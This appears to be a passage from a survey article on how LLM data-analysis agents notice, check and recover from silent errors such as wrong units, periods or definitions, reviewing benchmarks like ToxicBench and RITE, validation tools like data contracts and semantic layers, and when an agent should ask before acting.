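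Stronger models generally do better, but their performance varies with the kind of problem. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents on 120 faulty tool responses each, 40 of which contained outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. The best agent, which used a DeepSeek model, correctly handled 29 of these 40 responses and 76 of the other 80. The weakest, which used a Llama model, correctly handled 13 of the 40 and 64 of the 80. Many of the other 80 faults came with an error message, such as a refusal of access, but the bad data did not.

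None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current agents may notice considerably more. The studies also lack human baselines. Dutta and colleagues designed their tables to be easy for people to repair, and experts who knew what had changed in each file checked the tasks in TrustDABench, but neither group measured how often an analyst with an ordinary deadline would spot the problems. It is therefore too early to conclude that agents are worse at noticing problems than the people they replace.

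Problems also differ in where the evidence of them lies. Some are visible in the entry itself, such as a parcel's volume given as 21.5 kilograms, and GPT-5.2 solved about nine in ten of the tables with mistakes of this sort. In one *AgentCheck* task, the agents had to report India's current population, and the tool returned the figure from the 2011 census. The number looked reasonable, but the response included the year. Two agents read the year and gave a newer figure, while three presented the old one as current.

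The bottle order is harder than either, because the agent can't tell from the values, however carefully it checks them, that the supplier counts in cases and plans by the month. It would have to open the supplier's documentation, or ask, without having seen anything wrong. Neither RADAR nor TrustDABench tests this directly, since their tasks were made by damaging or rearranging consistent data. DiscRun-Bench comes closer because it includes conflicts between a file and its documentation. Sonnet and Haiku missed this kind of problem in 36 of 37 cases.

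## What happens when an agent does check

To correct a mistake, an agent must decide to check its work, find better evidence (such as the supplier's documentation), and then change its answer. It may not check, may check against the same misleading figure, or may find the right figure and keep the wrong answer.

### From a check to a corrected answer

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. They graded each agent's first complete solution and tracked what the agent did next. The agents checked 99.5% of these solutions. They detected 61% of the wrong ones and repaired 49% of the errors they detected, so they fixed roughly three in ten wrong solutions. When the agents checked a solution and found no problem, it was correct only 52% of the time.

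A general instruction to check may add little. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made one tool fail once during a longer task. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of runs when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but they still detected about 60% of wrong values. A warning did help two of the three models that Dutta and colleagues tested, but those models had only one small table to examine and were not carrying out a longer plan.

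An agent that suspects a value is wrong also needs to know where to find a better one. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), software warnings about suspicious tool results helped agents only when they came with a list of tools the agents could use to recover. Obtaining the evidence isn't always enough. In *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), the model MiMo-V2.5-Pro requested missing evidence substantially more often than it went on to make the right decision.

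Models can use a value that they are able to recognise as wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested whether twelve models could judge a supplied answer and, in separate trials, whether they would use it. On one set of logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them. Because the trials were separate, this mainly shows that models don't reliably apply a check they can perform unless they are asked to.

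For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence against the error had appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures probably exaggerate how often agents ignore such evidence, because runs in which an agent used it to correct the error would usually have succeeded and been excluded from the sample.

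### ToxicBench

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, built ToxicBench to follow an agent from a false tool result to its final answer. A program between the agent and its tools runs each tool normally but may alter the result before the agent sees it. For example, a tool returns Store B as the store with the highest revenue, at $450,000, and the program changes the name to Store A. The amount is still right, so checking whether it is plausible wouldn't reveal the error. The agent can find the error by reading the rows of the source table, which the program doesn't change.

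Other alterations multiply a total by some factor, use the wrong unit or denominator, swap the meanings of two columns or supply an outdated description of the data. The main test has 118 tasks on small invented tables of at most 12 rows. Tao and Yin measure four kinds of behaviour, each as a share of the runs in which the agent received an altered result:

- **Validation:** the agent later used a tool to get new, relevant evidence.
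- **Recovery:** the agent validated the result or explicitly noticed a problem, and gave the right answer.
- **Blind compliance:** the agent gave the false answer without validating the result or noticing a problem.
- **Adoption after checking:** the agent validated the result and still gave the false answer.

With GPT-5.4-mini in three common frameworks for building agents, the results were:

| Framework | Success, unaltered | Success, altered | Blind compliance | Recovery |
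|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% | 33% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% | 15% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% | 32% |

Success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, although in 14% to 26% of the runs the agent didn't make the targeted call and so never received an altered result. In a smaller test with three models, agents succeeded on 96% of the tasks with swapped column meanings, but on 50% of those in which the program had multiplied a total by a factor, an error that looks just like a wrong unit.

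### Comparing verification with a plain retry

Telling an agent to verify its answer also gives it a second chance at the task, which might help without any verification. Tao and Yin separated the two effects by running Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 118 tasks in four ways. Where there were two attempts, the second answer always counted:

| Method | What the second attempt receives | Success, altered | Average time |
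|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | – | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain retry | Only the original question | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Verification | The first answer and an instruction to check it against the source | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Verification with checklist | The same, with a list of things to check, such as units and denominators | 97% | 40 seconds |

A plain retry adds 11 percentage points over a single attempt, while the checklist seems to add 8, so the checklist's gain is no evidence that its instructions helped. The retry worked so well because the program altered only the first suitable result in each run. The second attempt could then get the right value from the same tool, even if the agent hadn't noticed anything wrong.

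Plain verification scores lower than a retry in the table, possibly because of scoring errors. Two people independently judged 200 runs, including some from each method, and agreed with the scoring program on 192. In the other eight, the program marked a correct answer as wrong, and six of those runs used plain verification. On 20 tasks with altered results, the human scores were 80% for one attempt, 100% for both the retry and plain verification, and 95% for the checklist. A second attempt therefore still helps, but these tests don't show whether an instruction to verify increases or reduces the benefit.

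Studies of programming agents have found the same problem with comparisons, because an agent can improve just by trying again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small models up to eight further attempts at programs that had failed a test. Showing a model with 1.5 billion parameters its failed program and the test results raised its success rate by 12.2 percentage points compared with no retry. Giving it only the original task again raised the rate by about 18 points. Models that saw their failed program often reproduced it almost unchanged. With 7 billion parameters, the difference between the two kinds of retry nearly disappeared. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a plain retry fixed 29.8% of an agent's 181 failures on real software bugs, and adding a memory of the failure brought no statistically significant gain.

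Retries are more useful in programming than in most data work, because a test can identify a successful attempt. An agent that gets two different sales totals has no such test for determining which one is right.

### When every check returns the same wrong value

A further experiment by Tao and Yin varied the evidence that the second attempt received. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 24 questions about public tables on penguins, cars and bicycle rentals, and got all of them wrong because the tool had returned a false figure. It then tried each question twice more with each method and kind of evidence:

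| Second attempt | Tool returns the right figure | Tool returns the false figure again |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 48 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |
| Review of the first answer | 47 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |

The outcome depended almost entirely on the evidence, and hardly at all on the choice between retry and review. The agent could have detected a false average by requesting the sum and the count, which the program had not altered, but no review that received the false figure again made this check.

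In a larger test, the program could alter results throughout a run. Across 1,572 runs with two attempts each, Tao and Yin found 101 cases in which agents adopted the false answer after checking. In 78 of them, every relevant check had also returned altered evidence. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but its result clearly matched the right answer in only one case. Most of these agents therefore got no usable evidence from checking. When the program altered every suitable result, blind compliance disappeared, but agents still adopted the false answer after checking in 3% to 38% of the affected runs, depending on the method and type of task.

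Retrying is unlikely to resolve a mismatch between sources, because the supplier's file will contain 80 however often the agent reads it. The successful retries in ToxicBench depend on a faulty result that disagrees with an intact source. In the bottle order, no tool has malfunctioned, and a second attempt would probably produce 160 again. The closest comparison is the experiment in which the tool kept returning the false figure and no second attempt succeeded, but the supplier's 80 is a true value that a manual or a delivery receipt could explain. ToxicBench doesn't test whether agents would look for such a document, since all checks in its main tasks use the same files as the original calculation.

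### RITE and errors that spread through a workflow

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how a wrong value affects later steps. They took nine e-commerce workflows from a company's systems, for tasks such as recommending products or summarising live sales broadcasts. They replayed each workflow up to a chosen value and then let an agent finish the task. Each of the 167 cases has three versions, where the value is right, plausible but wrong, or replaced by a visible failure.

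Depending on the model, the ten agents completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when the value was right, 51% to 56% after a visible failure, and 28% to 40% after a silent error. The results for the six types of silent error were:

| What the wrong value was | Noticed | Task completed | Completion relative to the right value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category that was too broad or too narrow | 10% | 14% | 18% |
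| A neighbouring category | 12% | 20% | 29% |
| A number in a neighbouring range | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Similar wording with a different meaning | 23% | 31% | 38% |
| A wrong attribute of the right person or item | 27% | 48% | 56% |
| A similar but different person or item | 26% | 51% | 61% |

Agents noticed wrong numbers more often than any other kind of error, but still completed few of the tasks that contained them. The category errors resemble differences in level of detail, but they involve how broad a label is rather than what one row represents. The numerical errors were subtler than most unit errors because the wrong number had to stay close to the right one.

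In one case, a user had spent a long time reading an article about shares, but the record listed its topic as cats. GLM-5.2 took this as a sign that the user liked pets. It then checked summaries of the user's videos, which covered comedy and daily life. None of them mentioned pets, but GLM-5.2 treated the lack of finance videos as confirmation and recommended canned cat food and litter boxes. The check returned real evidence but strengthened the error, because the agent looked only for signs of an interest in finance, not in pets.

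A wrong value doesn't always change the final action. For example, if a workflow only requires an average viewing time above 60 seconds, the action is the same whether the value is 64 or 77. A language model classified the error as one that would change the outcome in 146 of the 167 cases. Errors near the start of a workflow were easier to notice than those near the end, but agents completed fewer of the tasks with early errors (31% compared with 40%), perhaps because the wrong value passed through more later steps.

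When agents noticed an error, they completed 66% of tasks if they called the original tool again and 39% if they didn't. Some of this gap may reflect easier tasks or stronger models. Agents made such a call in 147 runs. They got the right value in 87, some other value in 60 and the original wrong value in none. Agents could still fail after getting the right value. For example, Qwen3.6-35B had to find the last comment in a broadcast whose recorded start and end times were 140 seconds late. It called the tool again, got the right times and used them to fetch the comments. It then assumed without evidence that the relevant part lasted ten minutes and chose a comment from much too early.

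Zhang and colleagues also had three models consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. All three noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often. GLM-5.2 more than tripled its repeat calls. But the gains in completed tasks were small, and Claude Opus 4.8 had none.

The completion rates are probably too low. In a sample of 100 runs, the automatic judge accepted 69 answers, while a majority of human judges accepted 89. The comparison between the three versions of each task is more reliable, because the judge applied the same standard to all of them. Recovery is easier in RITE than it would be with mismatched sources, because the agent can get the right value by calling the original tool again.

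### What makes a check informative

A check is informative only if its result would probably be different if the assumption were false. The strength of the evidence is the probability of the result if the assumption is true, divided by its probability if the assumption is false, as with agreeing fields in record linkage. A ratio of 1 means the check provides no evidence. For Luo and colleagues' agents, about 90% of correct solutions passed the agent's own check, but so did nearly 39% of wrong ones, so a pass only slightly more than doubled the odds that a solution was correct.

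In an example from Kawada and Kellis, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, but the answer is 127. An agent that checks only the last digit would catch a wrong answer of 138 but accept 137, because 137 and 127 both end in 7.

A second agent doesn't make a check more informative if it sees only what the first one saw. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. For the year 1920, 4,772 documents matched a search, but the search tool stopped at 20 and returned "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries gave three models the same 30 false answers, based on misleading outputs like this one, and asked whether the output supported each answer. All three models accepted every answer, but they rejected every answer when the output included the missing facts.

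The question also matters. In another test, two models judged each of 46 false answers that agents had written. They accepted this share:

| Question | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Clearer outputs did not solve every problem. The archive numbered its documents and its page scans separately. When users asked for a scan number that the tool's output didn't contain, agents made an unsupported claim in 94% of answers. They gave the document number as the scan number, even though the output labelled it as a document number. In some cases they used an identifier from the archive link instead.

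In the bottle order, several natural checks would give the same result whether the agent was right or wrong:

| Check | If 80 means bottles a week | If 80 means cases of 12 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the subtraction | 160 | 160 |
| Read the supplier's file again | 80 | 80 |
| Look up the pack size | 1 bottle | 12 bottles |
| Add up four weeks of delivery receipts | 320 bottles | 960 bottles |
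| Compare stock counts four weeks apart | 640 bottles fewer | No change |

Looking up the pack size is useful, but checking only that could make the order worse. An agent that corrected the unit but still read the figure as weekly would calculate a supply of 80 × 12 = 960 bottles a week, conclude that the shop was getting 720 too many, and perhaps cancel deliveries the shop needs. The agent can use the receipts to check the unit and the period together. It can also use the stock counts to check whether there is a shortage at all, which can reveal a mistake even if the agent doesn't know the cause.

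An agent can also check what its action did. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), having agents inspect the state of a system after a task reduced their rate of incorrect claims about the outcome by about 28 percentage points. GPT didn't improve, because it already reported outcomes cautiously. The shop's agent could read its order back from the supplier's system before the delivery leaves. If the confirmation lists "1,920 bottles" rather than just "160", the agent could catch the mistake while the shop can still cancel.

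## Checks that run outside the model

An agent that checks its own work has to decide to do so and know what to look for. Ordinary software can run the same test on every file, query or result, whether or not the agent suspects a problem. These validation checks take little effort to run, but they can only compare the data with something that a person or an earlier step has recorded. For example, the supplier's figure of 80 will pass every test until somebody records that it means cases per month.

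### Testing files as they arrive

Companies ran automatic tests on incoming data long before they used language models for analysis. In 2018, Amazon released Deequ, a library for writing tests of data much as programmers write tests of code. An engineer might require that every row has a product number, that no number appears twice and that no quantity is negative. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation, released the same year, can derive a description of a dataset from an initial sample, including each column's type and usual values. It flags later data that don't fit the description and, if the user sets a limit on changes in distribution, data that exceed it.

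These libraries are good at detecting changes. If the supplier switched its file from bottles to cases of 12, every quantity would fall to a twelfth of its old value, and a comparison with the previous file would reveal the same kind of shift that the logarithmic test for units detects. But if the file has always listed cases, the comparison shows no such shift. The 80 also passes the simpler tests, because it is present and is a positive whole number.

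### Data contracts

A data contract can record what such tests leave out. It is an agreement between the people who supply a dataset and those who use it, usually in a format that software can read. It lists the columns and their types, and it can also fix what the values mean and when new data will arrive. For the bottle order, the two sides could declare:

| Column | Unit | Period | Definition |
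|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's sales | Bottles | Week | Sold at the till |
| Supplier's quantity | Cases of 12 bottles | Calendar month | Promised deliveries |

With these declarations, software can block the subtraction until the units and periods agree. It can also convert the supplier's figure to about 222 bottles a week, using the kind of automatic conversion that context interchange performs. If the contract also declares what one row stands for, a procedure such as CalcG can find fan traps before any query runs.

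The contract has to stay accurate. If the supplier changes to cases of six without updating the contract, the software will still multiply by 12 and report twice the actual supply. People may trust that figure more than an undocumented one, so someone should occasionally compare it with the delivery receipts.

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a contract for each step of an analysis. The contract lists the columns the step needs, the permitted values and whether the number of rows should grow, shrink or stay the same. This saves people work, but if the model misunderstands a column, the contract may contain the same mistake.

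### Semantic layers

A semantic layer stores one approved definition of each metric, such as revenue, including its formula, which rows to include, the permitted groupings and the table joins. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), this replaces open-ended translation into SQL with the easier task of matching a question to defined business terms. *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) gives the example of broadband companies whose billing and network departments have different subscriber counts. A shared definition can settle whether trial, pending and suspended accounts count as subscribers.

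An agent can read the semantic layer as a document and write the query itself, or it can request a metric by name and let software write the query. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) gives each entry a description for the model and an exact column expression for the software. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the model can't name any table, column or join condition. If someone had defined revenue correctly, an agent restricted in this way couldn't multiply ORDER_AMT by a price.

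Many measurements of how much semantic layers help come from companies that sell them. Cube, one such company, published *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, in which a four-kilobyte document raised the accuracy of three models from 46–51% to about 68%. *Bounded Semantic Planning* cites a study by another vendor, dbt, in which a minimal layer scored 72.7% and direct SQL 64.5%. The layer answered only the questions within its scope.

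Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, provides evidence from outside these companies. Pillai, a data architect at Cox Automotive, gave Claude Opus 4.8 40 questions about real vehicle-safety complaints and recalls in the US, and wrote the reference queries by hand:

| What the model had | Correct values | Missing a required filter |
|---|---|---|
| Table structure only | 65% | 73% |
| Definitions of metrics and groupings | 68% | 0% |
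| The full system, with further rules and automatic checks | 100% | 0% |

In three repeat runs, the full system got 97% of the values right. The definitions alone eliminated the filter errors but hardly improved the answers. Only the full system received each user's access rules, so a third of the queries in the second row included data that the user wasn't allowed to see. This probably explains most of the wrong answers in that row.

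A larger test on invented car dealer data shows more clearly what the automatic checks added. With only the table structure, the model made grain errors on 15% of the questions, for instance by counting the lines of a repair order as separate orders, and adding definitions eliminated these errors. The share of correct values rose from 0% with the table structure alone to 50% with definitions and 95% with the full system. On the 82 questions that needed a query, the full system gave about 37 more correct answers than the model with definitions. But the checks triggered a revision request on only 9 of the 82, so at least 28 of the additional correct answers must have come from the extra information in the prompt.

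The full system never omitted a required filter with any of the four models tested, but Pillai scored it with the same checks that it had to pass before running a query. The checks also don't detect whether the layer covers the question. When asked for a year-over-year change, which had no approved definition, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a formula in all three runs. On these deliberately difficult questions, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, passed the filter check every time but got only 25% of the values right.

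### The RADAR runtime

While an agent works, software can compare each operation with what earlier operations found. The RADAR runtime by Yan and colleagues does this by having the agent use eight types of operation. For example, Scan loads a table, Probe inspects columns, Query runs SQL and Answer submits the result. The agent must name each query's inputs, so the runtime can look up their columns, row counts and any values it has already recorded.

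Suppose the agent wants the rows where the country is "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". The query would run and return nothing. The runtime rejects it in advance and returns the two actual values, but only if it has a complete list of what the column contains. The condition is:

0 < d ≤ τ, and the list has exactly d entries, all different

Here d is the number of different non-blank values in the column, and τ is the maximum number of values the runtime will collect. If the agent has seen only a preview of the first rows, "United States" might appear further down, so the runtime lets the query go ahead. This rule prevents many false alarms, but it also keeps the runtime from checking filters on columns with more than τ different values.

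The runtime also rejects a join between two tables of several rows each if the agent gives no condition for pairing the rows. For the two top-five rankings, it stopped the merge before 5 × 5 = 25 rows were produced, and the agent then paired the entries by rank. If the task requires every combination, the agent can state this explicitly.

Less conclusive signs lead to a warning instead. An empty result is sometimes correct, so if a join returns no rows, the runtime still runs the query but also reports the values in the join keys. In another case, a join succeeded but lost one year of data. The agent had run an inspection that revealed the missing year, and it used the runtime's record of that inspection to repair the join.

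### What the runtime prevented

Yan and colleagues compared the runtime with DS-STAR on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, using the same language model for both. The runtime reduced the number of silent errors by more than a quarter and also delivered more results:

| | DS-STAR | RADAR runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| No result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, share of deliveries | 41.8% | 28.1% |
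| Wrong transformation, share of deliveries | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, share of deliveries | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The checks account for only part of the improvement, because the runtime also explores the files more thoroughly at the start. Without the checks, feedback and automatic repairs, it made 377 silent errors. With all three but without the exploration, it made 409, about as many as DS-STAR. The checks seem to work well only when the agent has already gathered good evidence. The whole system, including the checks, cost $1.16 on one benchmark's 104 tasks, compared with $3.47 for DS-STAR. But on the easy questions of another benchmark, its accuracy was lower, at 80.6% compared with 86.1%.

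Transformation errors, such as a merge without a pairing condition, are often visible in the operation itself, but errors of scope or selection usually aren't. Suppose a user asks about Australia's tax year 2025–26, and the agent selects the rows where the year is 2025. The column contains that value, the query returns plenty of rows, and nothing in the records shows that the choice is wrong. To reject it, the runtime would need information that the column contains calendar years and that the user meant July to June. The same problem arises when an agent picks a table that includes logged-out users to answer a question about customers with accounts.

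Scope errors are therefore the category closest to mismatched definitions and periods, and they made up more than half of the runtime's remaining silent errors. But the category also includes other mistakes, such as selecting the wrong rows from a table that the agent understood correctly.

### Row counts and missing values

Some checks need no knowledge of the data at all. The monitor in Khurana's system looks at the table before and after each step and warns if:

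- the step removes at least 30% of the rows
- the number of rows grows at least fivefold
- the share of missing values rises by at least 20 percentage points.

A loss of 90% of the rows counts as critical. Khurana chose the limits using 30 tasks, to allow for legitimate steps, such as grouping, that also reduce the number of rows.

In one task, the system had to average a measure of geomagnetic activity from three files, each with 8,760 hourly measurements. The files had no header, so the code read the first row of measurements as column names and merged the tables on the wrong columns. In a trial with 100 rows, the merge multiplied the number of rows by 260 and raised the share of missing values in the join key by 45 percentage points. Both were far over the monitor's limits, and the system rewrote the merge before running it on the full data. The monitor made no calls to a language model.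 Khurana didn't measure how often the monitor prevents an error or raises a false alarm, so this case shows only that it can work.

A much smaller increase can be just as harmful. In the sales example, the join turned two revenue rows and three product rows into six. Both increases are below fivefold, but revenue tripled from 100 to 300. Figures can also repeat when the number of rows doesn't grow. If every delivery belongs to one product, joining products to deliveries gives one row per delivery but repeats each product's figures on all of its deliveries. A monitor that compares the row count with that of the deliveries table would miss this repetition, but comparing grains would detect it.

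Mismatches in unit, period and definition leave the row count unchanged, so counting rows doesn't catch them. The bottle order produces one row whether 80 means bottles or cases. A year of Robodebt data has 26 fortnights whether the incomes are actual or averaged, and England's death counts can have one row per day under either definition. Linking a record to the wrong person doesn't change the count either, as long as each record gets one link.

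The check for missing values has a similar gap, because it accepts a placeholder such as 9999.99 as a number. Such placeholders caused 18 failures in Khurana's 105 tasks from one benchmark. A fixed rule that removes them solved this problem, but someone first had to identify the placeholders.

### Warning signs in a finished query

Software can also look for suspicious features in a query and its result. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that wants to know how many women opened accounts at its Jesenik branch. The correct answer is 26, but the generated query returned 0. The query spelled the branch name differently from the database and searched for "Female" in a column that contains "F". It also matched client numbers with account numbers. Correcting only the two search terms would have changed the answer from 0 to 23, which is still wrong but less obviously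 so.

SQLens, the system that Gong and colleagues built, looks for 14 such warning signs. Software detects nine of them from the database, for instance by comparing each join with the declared keys, and a language model judges the other five. The table shows how seven of them performed on queries from CHESS, the most accurate of four query generators in the test. Precision is the share of flagged queries that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong queries that the sign flagged:

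| Warning sign | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Result is empty, or a column has only zeros or blanks | 98% | 13% |
| One of the filters matches nothing | 81% | 11% |
| Join doesn't follow the declared keys | 100% | 0.4% |
| Another table has the same columns | 63% | 6% |
| A value also appears in a more fitting column | 39% | 6% |
| Model finds other columns that might fit | 50% | 5% |
| Model judges the query to be wrong | 50% | 16% |

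The signs related to definitions are less reliable than an empty result. About 32% of CHESS's queries were wrong, so flagging queries at random would be right about 32% of the time. The sign for values that appear in several columns did only slightly better. None of the 14 signs covers units.

SQLens estimates each sign's reliability from how the signs agree with one another, so it needs no examples marked as right or wrong. Together, the signs flagged 45% of the wrong queries, while a model that simply judged each query flagged 16%, with about the same precision. But nearly half of the flagged queries were correct, and an agent that acts on a false alarm can do damage. When SQLens had a model revise the flagged queries, it fixed 40 and broke 12 correct ones. With DIN-SQL, a weaker generator, it fixed 303 and broke 20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, wrote all the queries, and current models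 probably make fewer of the obvious mistakes that such signs detect best.

### Auditing how the agent reached its answer

A correct answer can come from a wrong computation. For example, a query that wrongly includes trial accounts will still give the right revenue if those accounts have no revenue. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* proposes that agents record the tables, joins, filters, period and calculation they intend to use, so software can compare this plan with the query and the final answer.

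In its experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 100 database questions with each of three prompts. It got 20 to 24 right per prompt, and between 46% and 59% of those correct answers failed the audit. These percentages are very uncertain because there were so few correct answers, and the 95% interval for the 46% figure is 26% to 67%. The audit also rejected some queries only because they were written differently from the reference query. A company wouldn't have a reference query for a new question, but it could compare the agent's query with the agent's plan. That comparison would miss an error already in the plan, such as specifying a calendar quarter when the user meant a fiscal one.

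A log of the agent's tool calls can show that an answer has no source. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) tested agents that extract values from the datasheets of electronic components. One model gave correct values without opening any datasheet and invented the passages it quoted. A setting meant to enforce the answer format had blocked its tool calls. Ye and Lin wrote two rules to detect such runs. One flags a run if the agent never navigated the datasheet, and the other flags it if the agent neither searched the text nor extracted a table. The rules flagged none of 207 sound runs. They also flagged 50 planted failures, but that result was guaranteed because those runs lacked the very tools the rules check for.

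The rules can't detect when an agent reads the wrong source. In 100 further runs, the tools returned either nothing or the datasheet of a different component. The agents mostly declined to answer, but they answered in eight runs and were wrong each time. In six of those, the agent had accurately copied values from the wrong datasheet. An agent that reads 80 in the supplier's file and mistakes it for a number of bottles would also pass the rules, because its log would show that it opened the right file and quoted the right number.

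### Testing a definition on invented data

If a query uses the wrong definition, the current data may not reveal it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, consider a company that changes how it treats refunds. Under the old rule, a refund reduces sales in the month when the company pays it. Under the new rule, it reduces sales in the month of the original purchase. Suppose sales in January are 1,000:

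| Data | January under the old rule | January under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| No refunds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A refund of 100 in February for a January purchase | 1,000 | 900 |

A query that still uses the old rule looks correct until a refund occurs that the old and new rules treat differently. Software can find the error earlier by running the query on small invented datasets on which the two rules give different results. The invented data have to be possible in the real business. For instance, a refund can't exceed the purchase.

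Zhu and colleagues tested this on changes to the treatment of refunds and taxes, the exchange-rate date and which transactions count. In 144 cases, the query didn't follow the requested definition, but 63 of those queries (44%) still gave the right result on the current data. Testing on eight invented datasets exposed 137 of the 144. The method rejected none of the 36 cases classed as correct, but they were classed that way because the researchers' tests found no difference, so this is weak evidence about the rate of false alarms. The method also needs the approved definition as a program that can calculate the right result, and it doesn't help if the company has approved the wrong definition.

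### Which check catches which mismatch

The more a check depends on declarations, the more it can detect about units, periods and definitions:

| Check | Level of detail | Time period | Unit | Definition | What someone has to declare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on arriving files | Catches duplicate keys | Catches sudden changes | Catches sudden changes | Catches sudden changes | Rules, or a sound earlier file |
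| Comparison of grains, as in CalcG | Catches fan traps | Misses | Misses | Misses | What one row of each table stands for |
| Data contract | Catches if it includes the grain | Catches | Catches | Catches, but can't always convert | Unit, period and definition of each column |
| Semantic layer | Prevents for defined metrics | Prevents for defined metrics | Prevents for defined metrics | Prevents for defined metrics | Formula, filters, grain and joins of each metric |
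| RADAR runtime | Catches joins without a pairing condition | Catches only periods absent from the data | Misses | Catches only categories absent from the data | Nothing in advance |
| Row-count and missing-value monitor | Catches large increases and losses | Misses unless many rows disappear | Misses | Misses unless many rows disappear | Limits for each warning |
| SQLens | Catches some wrong joins | Misses unless the result is empty | Misses | Flags some similar columns, with many false alarms | Keys |
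| Audit of plan and query | Catches departures from the plan | Catches departures from the plan | Catches departures from the plan | Catches departures from the plan | The intended computation |
| Invented test data | Catches if a test covers it | Catches if a test covers it | Catches if a test covers it | Catches if a test covers it | An approved definition that software can run |

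## Training agents to check, and deciding when to ask or stop

When a check flags a possible mismatch, the agent has to decide whether to act, ask somebody or stop. The best choice depends on how likely a mismatch is, how much harm a wrong action would do, and how much time and effort asking would take.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose mismatches occur in 5% of an agent's tasks. A check catches 80% of them and also raises a false alarm in 10% of the clean tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, 50 have a mismatch, and the check catches 40 of these. It also raises 95 false alarms among the 950 clean tasks:

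chance of a mismatch after an alarm = 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

chance of a mismatch without an alarm = 10 ÷ (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

About seven in ten alarms are false, but the agent may still be right to ask each time. Let a wrong action cost 1,000 and a question cost 20, including the delay. If every mismatch leads to a wrong action unless the agent asks, acting costs p × 1,000 on average, where p is the chance of a mismatch. Asking is cheaper if:

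p > 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%

The agent should therefore ask after an alarm and act without one. The average costs per task are:

| Policy | Questions | Wrong actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Always ask | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ask after an alarm | 2.70 | 10 | 12.70 |

The threshold depends on whether the agent can undo its action. If the shop can cancel a wrong order for a fee of 50, asking is worthwhile only when the chance that the order is wrong exceeds 20 ÷ 50 = 40%, so the agent should place the order despite the alarm. If a wrong order can't be cancelled and costs 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and the agent should ask even without an alarm.

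But the shop can only cancel an order if somebody notices the mistake in time, and silent errors are hard to notice. Suppose the shop catches nine in ten wrong orders, and the others cost 1,000 each:

average cost of a wrong order = 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 145

The threshold is then about 14%, so the agent should ask after an alarm. It could skip the question only if the shop caught more than 98% of wrong orders in time.

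If nobody is available to answer, the agent can stop. Suppose not placing the order costs 100 because some shelves will be empty. Stopping is then better than acting if the chance of a mismatch is above 10%, which it is after an alarm.

A question is wasted if no answer to it would change what the agent does. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a shop with three completed orders worth 100 in total and a pending order with no recorded amount. A user who asks for total revenue may or may not want to include pending orders. If the missing amount is 0, the total is 100 either way, but if it is 50, the total is 100 without the pending order and 150 with it. The system runs the query under each combination of possible meanings and possible missing values. It asks about a choice only after finding two runs that differ in that choice alone and give different answers.

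Liang and colleagues tested this on 120 small sales tasks with four open choices each. Asking about all four always led to the right answer, but 79% of the questions were irrelevant. Their method also always found the right answer, and it asked only about 0.8 questions per task on average. A single run without questions was wrong in 580 of 1,920 simulated conversations. To ask fewer questions, the method needed 13 or 14 query runs per task, which takes little computing on a small database but may take a lot on a large one.

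In the bottle order, the agent could calculate the order under each meaning of 80. The shortage is 160 bottles if 80 means bottles a week and zero if it means cases every four weeks, so the agent should ask. Whether "month" means four weeks or a calendar month changes the weekly shortage by only 18 bottles. If the shop ignores shortages that small, the agent doesn't need to ask about the month. This method works only for meanings the agent has thought of, so an agent that never considered that 80 might count cases would not test that reading.

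### When agents ask now

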